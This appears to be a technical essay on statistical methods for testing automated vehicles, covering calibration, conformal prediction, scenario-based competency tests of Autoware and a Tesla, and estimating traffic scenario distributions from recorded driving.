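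Absolute scores transfer from simulation to reality less well than rankings do. *S2R-Bench* (2025) compares simulated and real disturbances for driving systems that locate objects in three dimensions. In one experiment, the most realistic fog simulation gave scores 187 per cent higher than real fog did. For changes in brightness, the best simulation came within 6.5 per cent of the real score in a system that combines camera images with lidar. A buyer who needs a failure rate, not just a ranking, would have to know which of these cases applies.

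Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training images from the web already include blur and compression damage, so newer models' high scores on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity instead of an ability to cope with the unfamiliar. This matters more for claims about unforeseen disturbances than for a failure rate, because a model that has learned to handle blur will fail less often where blur is common.

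### Calibration depends on the mix of scenes

Besides detecting objects, a perception system usually reports how confident it is. Engineers call it calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

The probability on the left depends on which scenes the system meets. Suppose the invented detector makes one report per scene and attaches a confidence of 90 per cent to every report. With six clear scenes to every foggy one, it is right $(6 \times 95 + 60)/7 = 90$ per cent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. With one clear scene to every foggy one, the same detector is right only 77.5 per cent of the time. Calibration is therefore a property of a model and a distribution together, and a claim that a detector is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution.

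Researchers commonly measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the reports into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of reports in its bin. The detector's ECE is 0 at six to one and 0.125 at one to one. It is 0.05 in clear weather alone, where the detector is underconfident, and 0.30 in fog alone, where it is overconfident. Someone who sees only the pooled 0 can't detect either error. A detector that is calibrated within each kind of weather stays calibrated when only the proportions change.

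Mahin and colleagues measured ECE separately in each condition. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, it rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, and for Faster R-CNN it rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain. The three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in every condition. But ECE covers only the objects a detector reports, so it doesn't account for pedestrians the detector misses. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of people in the clear images and 36 per cent at night, while its ECE fell slightly.

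Combining several models into an ensemble doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) finds that ensembles label images more accurately under noise, blur and artificial fog, but that their effect on calibration depends on the calibration measure and on how the models' outputs are combined.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids relying on a model's own confidence. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, and it turns a record of past errors into a margin with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a vehicle has to predict where the car ahead will be in three seconds, and engineers want to draw a circle that contains the true position 90 per cent of the time. They proceed as follows:

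1. They train a prediction model and then leave it unchanged.
2. They run it on 99 calibration cases that it has not seen, and measure how many metres off each prediction is.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 2 metres.
4. Around every new prediction, they draw a circle with a radius of 2 metres.

With $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, they take the error at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

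The guarantee follows from counting. Adding the new case's error to the 99 calibration errors makes 100. If the new case is no different in kind from the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and in 90 of those ranks it lies within the circle. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model gets larger circles.

The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Calibration cases from clear days followed by a new case from fog do not, because the foggy case is likely to have one of the larger errors. The 90 per cent is also an average over all new cases, so the rate in fog can be much lower.

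*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested prediction ranges on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. The target was 90 per cent coverage, meaning that 90 per cent of true values should fall inside the predicted range. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, average coverage was 90.2 per cent when test and calibration cases came from the same distribution. It fell to 82.2 per cent when the test cases overrepresented low sound frequencies and a thick boundary layer (the slowed air next to the wing's surface).

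A shift can also make the ranges too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on nuScenes, a collection of recorded urban drives. Regions calibrated on traffic slower than 5 metres per second contained 99.8 per cent of the true paths of faster vehicles, against a target of 90. This shows that the fast vehicles were easier to predict. The paper treats it as evidence that the guarantee holds when speed changes, but regions calibrated on fast vehicles would probably have been too small for slow traffic. A planner that uses oversized regions also has to make the vehicle brake or swerve to avoid space that the other car will almost never enter.

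### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee with importance weights, the same ratio of operational to test probability that corrects a failure rate. Each calibration error counts in proportion to its weight when the engineers look for the 90 per cent point. If $w(x_i)$ is the weight of case $i$ and $x$ is the new case, the share of calibration case $i$ is

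$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

The new case also has a share, and the method treats its unknown error as infinitely large. If that share exceeds $\alpha$, the circle becomes infinite. This happens when the new case is common in operation but very rare in calibration, so the calibration data can't justify a finite circle.

Suppose the engineers have 600 clear and 100 foggy calibration cases. A 2-metre circle contains the true position in 95 per cent of the clear cases and 60 per cent of the foggy ones. Without weights they choose 2 metres, which gives 90 per cent coverage on their data but only 77.5 per cent in a place where half the scenes are foggy. For that place, a foggy case should count six times as much as a clear one. If a 4-metre circle contains 98 per cent of clear positions and 82 per cent of foggy ones, the weighted method gives a circle of roughly 4 metres,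 and coverage there returns to 90 per cent.

In the wing experiment, weighting with the true ratio raised coverage from 82.2 to 90.8 per cent. The results varied more from one split to another, because unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

For the 700 cases in the example, it gives about 343.

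The correction works only for covariate shift, where inputs change in frequency but the outcomes for a given input stay the same. It can account for more fog, but not for a city where drivers brake later in otherwise identical situations. Even after a perfect correction, the circles in the example still miss 18 per cent of the cars in fog.

To meet the target in fog as well, engineers can calibrate separately for each kind of weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tried this with a related method, conformal risk control, which sets an object detector's confidence threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a limit. With the limit at 20 per cent and one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. With separate thresholds, it missed between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent in each of fog, rain, snow and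 sand. On another dataset, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night with a threshold set on clear days, and separate thresholds again brought the share within the limit.

A miss rate below 20 per cent in every kind of weather stays below 20 per cent in any mix of them, so this guarantee doesn't depend on how often each occurs. But the detector produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image at night when held to its miss-rate limit, compared with 1.6 to 6.2 in the first dataset's four kinds of weather, so the number of false alarms a vehicle gets in a year still depends on how much of its driving is at night. The vehicle must also recognise the weather to pick the right threshold, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably isolate fog with their camera-based methods.

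### When the weights are estimates

Nobody knows the true weights in real traffic. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from operational ones. If it gives an input a probability $\hat{p}(x)$ of coming from operation, the estimated weight is

$$\hat{w}(x) = \frac{\hat{p}(x)}{1-\hat{p}(x)}$$

This requires a sample of operational inputs, but not their outcomes. In the wing experiment, coverage with estimated weights averaged 91.0 per cent, as good as with the true weights. The test was easy because it had five input variables and an artificial shift that one of the two classifiers could represent exactly.

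With estimated weights, the guarantee holds for the distribution those weights imply, which may not be the real one. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) uses a bound by Lei and Candès, under which coverage falls short by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any one set of scenarios. If the engineers put the share of fog at a third when it is really a half, the distance is one sixth, and the guarantee drops from 90 to about 73 per cent.

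The actual loss is often much smaller. Suppose a 3-metre circle contains 97 per cent of clear positions and 76 per cent of foggy ones. The engineers would choose it based on their estimate of one third fog, but its real coverage would be 86.5 per cent. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports simulations in which the error that affected coverage was between 4 and 28 times smaller than the total variation distance. Errors in the weights don't affect coverage if they concern features that don't affect how well the model predicts, such as, perhaps, the colour of the car ahead. But the engineers can't calculate the smaller error from their data, so they can't safely claim it in advance.

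The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and in the same simulations many single sets fell short. With estimated weights and 2,000 calibration cases, median coverage was 90 per cent, as intended, but between 45 and 57 per cent of the calibration sets gave less than that. A manufacturer has only one calibration set and can aim for higher coverage to be safe, but very large weights make the necessary margin impractical. When one estimate in the simulations gave some cases a weight of 36, the margin exceeded the 10 per cent of misses permitted.

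*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) therefore caps large weights. The cap introduces a bias, which engineers can estimate and compensate for by raising the target coverage. In driving, the largest weights belong to scenarios that are common on the road but scarce in the calibration set, so collecting more of those scenarios would reduce the need for a cap and the resulting bias.

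## What can tests that ignore likelihood show?

Some claims about a vehicle don't depend on how often a situation occurs. If a manufacturer says that its vehicle always stops for pedestrians, one avoidable collision with a pedestrian in a test refutes the claim, even if the situation comes up once in a century. Testers can therefore find defects without a model of how often situations occur in traffic, but they need one to estimate how often those defects will cause harm, or what failure rate they can infer from tests with no failures.

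### Searching for critical scenarios

Zhang and colleagues call a scenario critical if it carries a risk of harm that engineers need to examine explicitly. The risk often comes from a combination of conditions. For example, glare may make a camera miss the car in front, but this is dangerous only if that car is close.

Researchers usually find such combinations by running a search algorithm in a simulator. The algorithm runs a batch of scenarios, scores each by how close the vehicle came to a collision, slightly alters the most dangerous ones, and runs the new batch. The best argument for this method is that it uses computing time on scenarios where the system is weak, while random draws from ordinary traffic are nearly all uneventful. Engineers can also replay a failure until they find the fault, repair it, and rerun the scenario to check the repair.

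A collision proves a defect only if a competent driver could have avoided it. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi mention researchers who discard scenarios in which the collision is unavoidable from the start, but they themselves think such scenarios can still be relevant for testing.

A search can't provide a failure rate. DeepScenario, a public dataset that Song and colleagues examine, contains 33,530 simulated scenarios produced by searching for failures of the driving software Apollo. Of these, 1,050 (3.1 per cent) involve collisions. A better search algorithm would have raised that percentage without any change to Apollo. Similarly, if a search finds no collisions, the vehicle may be safe or the algorithm may be poor.

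### Covering the parameter space

Testers who don't trust an algorithm to find the weak spots can spread their tests over the whole parameter space, for instance by varying gap and speed in small steps and testing every combination. The results remain useful when the vehicle moves to another city, where the same combinations occur in different proportions.

Coverage can even prove that a vehicle is safe between the tested cases, if its safety margin can't change too abruptly. Let $m(c)$ be the smallest distance that the vehicle keeps from other road users in case $c$. If this distance changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the parameters, then a test of case $c_0$ guarantees that

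$$m(c) \ge m(c_0) - L\,\lVert c - c_0 \rVert$$

Suppose that in one test a vehicle stays at least 3 metres from a car that cuts in, and that changing the starting gap by one metre changes that distance by at most 2 metres. The test then rules out a collision for every starting gap within 1.5 metres of the tested one. If the regions ruled safe in this way cover the whole scenario space, the vehicle is safe throughout it, under any traffic distribution.

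In practice, testers rarely know $L$ for a vehicle whose software they can't inspect. The number of tests also grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of two parameters make 100 cases, but ten values for each of ten parameters make ten billion. Zhang and colleagues list coverage and this growth in the number of scenarios among the field's open problems. Even complete coverage doesn't show whether the cases that fail happen every day or almost never.

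### The Behavioral Competency Test

Fixed pass-or-fail tests for automated vehicles check a short list of skills, as a driving examiner does, which keeps the number of tests manageable. Every manufacturer faces the same cases, so outsiders can repeat the tests and compare the results, and nobody has to agree on a model of traffic first.

The Behavioral Competency Test, which Liu and colleagues compare to a human driving test, is a recent and unusually careful example. Each competency is one skill, such as responding to a cut-in. The testers work out how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision in each possible case, then sort the cases into bands by how often human drivers brake that hard. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues took the data on human braking from 11,701 recorded events.

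| Risk band | Braking needed, in m/s² | Share of human responses in this range | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | below 0.27 | 20% | No |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | 70% | Yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | 9% | Yes |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | 1% | Yes, most densely |
| Infeasible | above 7.06 | none | No |

The test thus uses traffic data to judge difficulty, but it doesn't run cases in proportion to how often they occur. In a related competency with the same bands, where a car in the next lane drifts over, 45 of the 108 runs were high-risk. Each case runs three times, and a vehicle passes a competency only if it has no collisions in any of the cases.

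To get from a finite number of passes to a claim about all cases, Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass its neighbours. The neighbourhood has a radius of one divided by the case's risk, so an easy pass vouches for a larger region than a hard one. After $n$ passes, their confidence in the competency is

$$\text{Conf}(n) = 1 - \int_{\mathcal{C}} p(\text{fail at } c \mid n \text{ passes})\,q(c)\,dc$$

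Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the region that the neighbourhoods cover, and $q(c)$ weights each point in it by its radius. The integral is the average chance of a hidden failure in that region.

$q$ gives easy cases more weight because they have larger neighbourhoods, so this confidence is not the chance of surviving a cut-in on the road. The chance of a hidden failure is also assumed, not measured. Liu and colleagues set it to zero around every passed case in their cut-in example. Taken literally, the formula then gives 100 per cent confidence after even one pass. They chose their test cases for a confidence level of 95 per cent, so that figure must come from elsewhere in the procedure, perhaps from the share of the parameter space that the neighbourhoods cover.

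### What Autoware's failures revealed

Liu and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. They ran 783 cases covering 14 competencies, and Autoware passed six of the competencies: handling cut-ins, following another car, responding to a car drifting over from the next lane, handling pedestrians at a crosswalk, getting past a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and responding to traffic lights. The software received the exact positions of other road users, so the test measured its decisions and not its ability to detect them.

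The eight failures are a good argument for this kind of testing. Autoware hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 78 of 99 runs. When an oncoming car strayed into its lane, it did not steer aside in any of 153 runs. In two of the roundabout cases, it drove ahead of a merging car, started braking about 3 metres before the point where their paths crossed, slowed to a crawl just past it, and was hit from behind every time. A developer can start working on these problems without knowing how often they occur in Michigan.

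The passes are less informative. Autoware never touched the stopped vehicle, but in one case it drove past with only 24 centimetres to spare. In a pass-or-fail result, this looks the same as a pass with two metres of clearance, so Liu and colleagues also report safety margins.

### Do neighbouring cases behave alike?

The detailed results count against the neighbour assumption. In one competency, another car turns right into Autoware's path. Case 44 ran three times with almost identical starting conditions. When the cars started 1.26 to 1.28 seconds from a collision at their current speeds, Autoware braked and got through. When they started 1.25 seconds from a collision, it didn't brake and crashed. Case 45 also had both outcomes. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the same case will pass again, and even weaker evidence that its neighbours will pass.

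Autoware also failed often in the low-risk band, where the neighbourhoods are largest. With a car turning left across its path, it crashed in 39 of 96 low-risk runs and 75 of 123 high-risk ones. With pedestrians away from a crosswalk, it crashed in 21 of 27 low-risk runs and 33 of 45 high-risk ones. This weakens a possible defence of the test, that these cases get small neighbourhoods because they are hard. The bands describe how hard a human would find a case, and this software evidently has different weaknesses.

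The reason seems to be that Autoware switches between behaviours. In the right-turn competency, it braked in every run that avoided a collision and in none that ended in one, even though the braking needed was within the tyres' limits. A small change in the starting conditions can therefore cause a large change in the outcome, and there is no useful limit on how fast the margin $m(c)$ changes. The neighbour assumption may work better for a vehicle that always brakes in proportion to the danger, but testers would have to establish that first.

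The assumption did not change the verdicts for Autoware, because the tests produced collisions in all eight failed competencies. It would matter for a better system that fails only in small sets of scenarios. Only three of the 72 right-turn cases produced a collision, and if the sample had missed them, Autoware would have received a certificate for a skill it lacks.

### Ten passes with a Tesla

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on the real test track. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can safely drive over. In one scenario the dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in the other the child crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five in each scenario.

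If these ten cases were random draws from the situations a Tesla encounters, a vehicle that fails in a quarter of all situations would still pass all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after ten passes would be 26 per cent, which is too high to be useful to a regulator.

Even the 26 per cent doesn't apply, because the cases weren't drawn at random. The testers picked at least one case from each risk band, for two situations, at about 20 miles per hour on one test road. No statistical formula can turn their results into a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the probability of picking each case has no known relation to its probability on the road.

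Five cases per skill can also easily miss a defect. If a laboratory had picked five of Autoware's 72 right-turn cases at random, it would have had an 80 per cent chance of missing all three failures. Liu and colleagues present the track tests only to show that the method works with real vehicles, and use a separate simulation, the Driving Intelligence Test, for crash rates. The ten passes do rule out some crude defects, such as never braking for a child in the road.

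### Measuring the dangerous share of scenario space

Zhou and colleagues go further than a pass or fail with their comparison by dangerous share, which they call the volume-based method. For a car following another in one lane, it works as follows:

1. They set limits for every parameter: gaps of 5 to 100 metres, speeds of 0 to 40 metres per second, and accelerations of the leading car between −4 and 2 metres per second squared.
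2. They draw the starting conditions at random within these limits, and a new acceleration for the leading car every 0.2 seconds.
3. They simulate how the vehicle under test responds, and call the scenario dangerous if the time to collision ever drops to one second or less.
4. They repeat this up to a million times and report the share of dangerous scenarios.

The share of scenarios that are dangerous has no meaning as an absolute number. For the same vehicle, it rises from 3.6 per cent when scenarios last 0.2 seconds to 17.2 per cent when they last five seconds, because a longer scenario has more time to become dangerous. The share also includes scenarios that no vehicle could have survived. Zhou and colleagues accept these limits and use the share only to compare vehicles.

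Their argument that crash rates would rank highly automated vehicles in roughly the same order takes the form of a theorem. In the proof, scenarios that are dangerous for both vehicles cancel out. Let $V_X$ be the share of the space that is dangerous only for vehicle X, and $\bar{p}_X$ the average probability density of those scenarios in real traffic, relative to an even spread. With the same notation for vehicle Y, the difference in the real frequency of danger is

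$$P_X - P_Y = \bar{p}_X V_X - \bar{p}_Y V_Y$$

The volume-based method leaves out both densities. Zhou and colleagues justify this by assuming that the scenarios in which only one vehicle is in danger are about equally probable. If X has the larger volume, the ranking is right only if $\bar{p}_Y/\bar{p}_X$ is smaller than $V_X/V_Y$. When the two volumes are similar, even a small difference in density can reverse the ranking.

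A case where the assumption fails is easy to construct. In this example, gaps range from 5 to 105 metres and the leading car's speed ranges from 0 to 40 metres per second. Vehicles X and Y are in danger only at gaps below 6 metres, which make up a hundredth of the range. At those gaps, X is in danger if the leading car's speed is below 5 metres per second, and Y is in danger if that speed is 30 to 34. The traffic shares in the last two rows of the table are invented.

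| How scenarios are weighted | X in danger | Y in danger | Safer vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly by speed | 0.125% | 0.100% | Y |
| Evenly by braking distance | 0.016% | 0.160% | X |
| By frequency in a city | 1% | 0.001% | Y |
| By frequency on a motorway | 0.02% | 0.5% | X |

Both vehicles score as excellent on the volume-based measure, which ranks Y first. That ranking is correct in the city but wrong on the motorway. It holds only if Y's dangerous scenarios are at most 1.25 times as dense as X's, and on the motorway they are about 30 times as dense.

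The second row shows that the ranking can depend on how the scenarios are described, even without any traffic. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so an engineer who describes the same scenarios by the leading car's braking distance and spreads the tests evenly over it gets the opposite ranking. Ignoring probabilities therefore doesn't make the method neutral, because the choice of parameters sets the weights instead.

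Zhou and colleagues' claim that rare scenarios are as easy to sample as common ones is true of individual scenarios, but whole types of scenario may almost never be sampled. A five-second scenario contains 25 separate draws of the leading car's acceleration, which usually average out to gentle braking. The leading car brakes at more than 3 metres per second squared on average, as in an ordinary emergency stop, in fewer than one in a billion of these scenarios, so a million simulations will almost certainly not include such a stop.

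They applied the method to models of the adaptive cruise control in six production cars. The model with the smallest dangerous share also aims for the shortest following distance, about half a second behind the car in front. They explain that it reacts strongly to differences in speed, which could well make it safer from any given starting point. But the simulation gives every model the same starting gaps. In steady traffic at 30 metres per second, this model would eventually settle about 14 metres behind the leading car, and the most cautious one about 73 metres behind. The closer-following model would therefore meet short gaps far more often, and the dangerous share doesn't account for that.

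### How realistic are generated collisions?

A generated collision is more useful to engineers if something like it could happen on a road. Few researchers have checked whether generated collisions meet this condition. Song and colleagues, who found no established measure of realism, compared DeepScenario's collisions with reports that manufacturers filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles after collisions during test drives. DeepScenario uses a map of San Francisco, so both sets of collisions involve California roads.

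The generated and real collisions differed significantly in their distributions of five attributes: weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision. Yet the generated collisions were similar to the real ones when each collision was treated as a point and the distances between points were measured.

These results are compatible, because many generated collisions may closely resemble a real one even if the set as a whole contains, for example, far too many in the rain. The similarity suggests that the collisions are worth investigating individually, but the dataset shouldn't be used to estimate how often each kind of collision happens, because its distribution differs from the real one.

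The similarity is fairly weak evidence, however. None of the five attributes is a speed or a distance, so two rear-end collisions on a dry road in daylight look identical even if one happened at walking pace and the other at motorway speed. The real collisions also involved vehicles from several manufacturers, while the generated ones involved only Apollo, which could explain some of the difference in distributions. Song and colleagues call the comparison a proof of concept and consider both datasets too small.

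### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

If automated vehicles mostly crash in ordinary scenarios, searching for extreme ones is a poor use of time. Liu and colleagues use this argument to support testing basic skills. They say that over 90 per cent of crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and they attribute the figure to Abdel-Aty and Ding's matched case-control analysis of accidents involving autonomous and human-driven vehicles, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. The percentage depends on what counts as unusual, which they don't explain.

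A share of crashes is also different from a risk. To get the risk per mile, one has to divide the crashes in each kind of condition by the miles driven in it, and crash records don't contain the miles that ended without a crash. If $s$ is the share of crashes in ordinary conditions and $e$ the share of miles driven in them, then

$$\frac{\text{risk per mile in unusual conditions}}{\text{risk per mile in ordinary conditions}} = \frac{1-s}{s} \times \frac{e}{1-e}$$

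If $s$ is exactly 90 per cent and 99 per cent of miles are ordinary, unusual conditions are 11 times as dangerous per mile as ordinary ones. If 90 per cent of miles are ordinary, the two are equally dangerous, and if 80 per cent are, ordinary conditions are more than twice as dangerous. The value of $s$ is the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether automated vehicles handle ordinary conditions well or badly.

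It does support the narrower conclusion that Liu and colleagues draw. If the figure is right, a developer who eliminated every crash in unusual conditions would prevent fewer than one crash in ten, so tests confined to those conditions would miss most crashes. But this doesn't count against searching for rare combinations of gaps and speeds, because a crash on a dry road in clear weather, with nobody driving dangerously, can still begin with one that a vehicle meets once in a million miles.

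## How is a scenario distribution estimated from recorded driving?

To turn test results into a failure rate, analysts need to know how often each type of scenario occurs and how its details vary. They usually record ordinary traffic, detect and count the scenarios in it, describe each one by the same parameters, and fit a distribution to the values. De Gelder and colleagues do this for TNO's StreetWise database.

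For instance, *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) used 63 hours of recorded driving. Twenty people drove the same car along a prescribed route, mostly on motorways, while three radars and a camera tracked the surrounding traffic. The recordings contained 1,150 cases of a leading car braking and 289 cut-ins.

### Exposure and parameters

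Estimating exposure takes one division. If analysts find $n$ scenarios of a type in $T$ hours, the estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{T}$$

which gives 4.6 cut-ins and 18.3 braking events per hour. This assumes that the recorded hours resemble the hours in which the system will operate.

The other estimate is a probability density $f(x)$, which describes how likely the parameter values $x$ are once a cut-in occurs. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which a vehicle meets cut-ins with those values:

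$$r(x) = \lambda\, f(x)$$

If 2 per cent of cut-ins leave a gap below 10 metres, a car that meets 4.6 cut-ins per hour meets one of these about every 11 hours.

Analysts keep the two estimates separate because they can change for different reasons. A new motorway junction might double the number of cut-ins without changing how drivers carry them out, while a lower speed limit might change how drivers cut in but not how often. Exposure is also much easier to estimate than $f$, which has to cover every combination of values that could occur, based on only a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

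The simplest estimator of $f$ is a histogram. Analysts divide the range of a parameter into bins of width $w$ and count the examples $n_b$ in each. With $N$ examples in total, the density in a bin is

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{n_b}{N w}$$

This assumes that all values within a bin are equally likely. For categories such as weather, the estimate is just each category's share, $n_b/N$.

Histograms work well for one or two parameters. With four parameters and ten bins for each, there are 10,000 cells, so even 3,000 cut-ins would leave at least 7,000 empty. An empty cell gets a probability of zero, so any test from that cell has an importance weight of zero, and a failure in that test doesn't count towards the estimated failure rate.

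### What assuming independence can cost

One way to avoid empty cells is to estimate each parameter's distribution separately and multiply the results. This is correct only if the parameters are independent, which they rarely are in traffic.

Suppose that 10 per cent of cut-ins in a region happen in rain, 20 per cent at night and 15 per cent at low speed. Under independence, the share with all three is

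$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.3\%$$

or 30 in 10,000 cut-ins. But suppose it rains more at night there, so that 30 per cent of the rainy cut-ins happen at night, and that traffic slows down on rainy nights, so that 40 per cent of those are at low speed. The true share is then

$$0.10 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 = 1.2\%$$

or 120 in 10,000. Independence gives a quarter of the true figure. The error can also go the other way. If the roads are so empty on rainy nights that only 5 per cent of those cut-ins are at low speed, the true share is 0.15 per cent and independence doubles it. In both cases the separate shares for rain, night and low speed are exactly right, so checking the parameters one at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake.

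A Bayesian network keeps the dependences that matter and drops the rest. Analysts draw arrows between variables, for example from rain and night to speed, and estimate each variable's probabilities given only the variables that point to it, its "parents":

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_d) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A full table for ten two-valued factors needs 1,023 probabilities, but a network in which no factor has more than two parents needs at most 35. This reduction relies on the assumption that each factor depends on earlier ones only through its parents. If an analyst leaves out the arrow from rain to night in the example, the network gives 0.8 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent, even though it models speed correctly.

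For continuous parameters, analysts can use a copula, a function that describes dependence separately from the distribution of each parameter. For two parameters with densities $f_1$ and $f_2$ and cumulative distributions $F_1$ and $F_2$, the joint density is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = c\big(F_1(x_1), F_2(x_2)\big)\, f_1(x_1)\, f_2(x_2)$$

where $c$ is the copula density. The formula itself assumes very little, but analysts have to choose a family for $c$, and this choice matters most for extreme values. Take a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. If one parameter is among its most extreme 1 per cent of values, the other is too about one time in eight. At the most extreme 0.01 per cent, this falls to about one in forty. If drivers who cut in with tiny gaps also tend to cut in at extreme speeds, this copula will make the combination too rare, even if it fits ordinary cut-ins well.

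### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation (KDE) needs neither bins nor a chosen shape for the distribution. It places a small bump, called a kernel, on every recorded example and averages the bumps. With $N$ examples $x_i$ and $d$ parameters, the estimate is

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{N h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is usually a Gaussian and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps. Dependence between parameters is included automatically, because each bump sits where a real combination of values occurred.

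The bandwidth matters more than the shape of the kernel. A bandwidth that is too small makes the estimate mostly reproduce the recorded examples, and one that is too large blurs real differences. TNO's researchers choose the bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove one example, estimate the density at that point from the others, repeat for every example, and keep the bandwidth that makes the removed examples most probable overall.

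A computer can easily draw a new scenario by picking a recorded one at random and adding Gaussian noise to its parameters. This method assumes that unrecorded scenarios resemble recorded ones to within about a bandwidth. It also assigns some probability to impossible values. If one recorded cut-in left a gap of 2 metres and the bandwidth is 3 metres, a quarter of the probability spread around that example falls on negative gaps. Analysts have to remove those draws or transform the parameter first.

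KDE also needs far more data as the number of parameters grows, so analysts tend to describe scenarios using few parameters. They might assume that a braking car's speed follows part of a sine wave, which leaves only the change in speed, the final speed, the duration and the following distance to estimate. These parameters can't describe a driver who brakes, hesitates and brakes again, so the estimated distribution omits that pattern.

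### Letting the data choose the parameters

In their 2022 study, de Gelder and colleagues avoid choosing a shape in advance. They describe each braking event by the leading car's acceleration at 50 moments, plus the duration, initial speed and initial time gap, which makes 53 numbers. They then use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix method, to find the patterns that account for most of the variation among the events. Each event becomes the average event plus a mixture of these patterns:

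$$\alpha \odot x_i \approx \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sigma_j v_{ij} u_j$$

Here $x_i$ holds the 53 numbers, $\alpha$ rescales each of them, $\mu$ is the average rescaled event, $u_j$ is a pattern, $\sigma_j$ is its overall strength, and $v_{ij}$ is how much of it event $i$ contains. The rescaling stops the 50 acceleration values from outweighing the duration, speed and gap. Four patterns capture 90.4 per cent of the variance, so KDE needs to estimate a density for only four numbers. For cut-ins, which start with 103 numbers, the researchers keep three patterns, which capture 84.5 per cent of the variance.

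They compared this method with simpler ones, using a score that falls as the generated scenarios get closer to recorded scenarios that weren't used to fit the method.

| Parameters | Distribution | Treated as independent? | Braking | Cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From SVD | KDE | No | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| From SVD | KDE | Yes | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| From SVD | Gaussian | No | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Fixed in advance | KDE | No | 2.65 | 1.70 |
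| Fixed in advance | KDE | Yes | 2.31 | 1.67 |
| Fixed in advance | Gaussian | Yes | 4.76 | 1.69 |

The choice of parameters mattered more than the choice of distribution. However, the score is somewhat biased towards SVD, because it measures distance on the same rescaled numbers that SVD is designed to approximate. For cut-ins, treating the SVD parameters as independent gave a slightly better score. With only 231 cut-ins, a simplifying assumption can remove more noise than it adds error. For braking, with 920 examples, the same assumption made the result clearly worse.

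An estimated distribution can score well on typical scenarios and still misrepresent dangerous ones. SVD smooths the acceleration, so it can remove brief, hard braking. It did preserve the average deceleration in the five events that required the hardest braking from the following car, and it kept the time gaps to within 0.03 seconds. But de Gelder and colleagues warn that if the recordings contain no emergency stops or reckless cut-ins, the method is unlikely to generate any, even with importance sampling. The generated cars also follow fixed paths, so they don't react to the vehicle under test.

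### Normalizing flows, and a factor of 40

Normalizing flows cope better with many parameters. A flow starts from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and a neural network learns how to stretch and bend it until it fits the data. If $g$ is the learned transformation and $x = g(z)$, the density is

$$p_x(x) = p_z\big(g^{-1}(x)\big)\left|\det \frac{\partial g^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for stretching, which lowers the density where the transformation moves points apart. For example, $g(z) = 20\,e^{z/2}$ turns a standard Gaussian variable into positive gaps with a median of 20 metres. Real flows chain several learned transformations. Their accuracy depends on whether some smooth, reversible transformation of a Gaussian describes the traffic, and whether there are enough data to find it.

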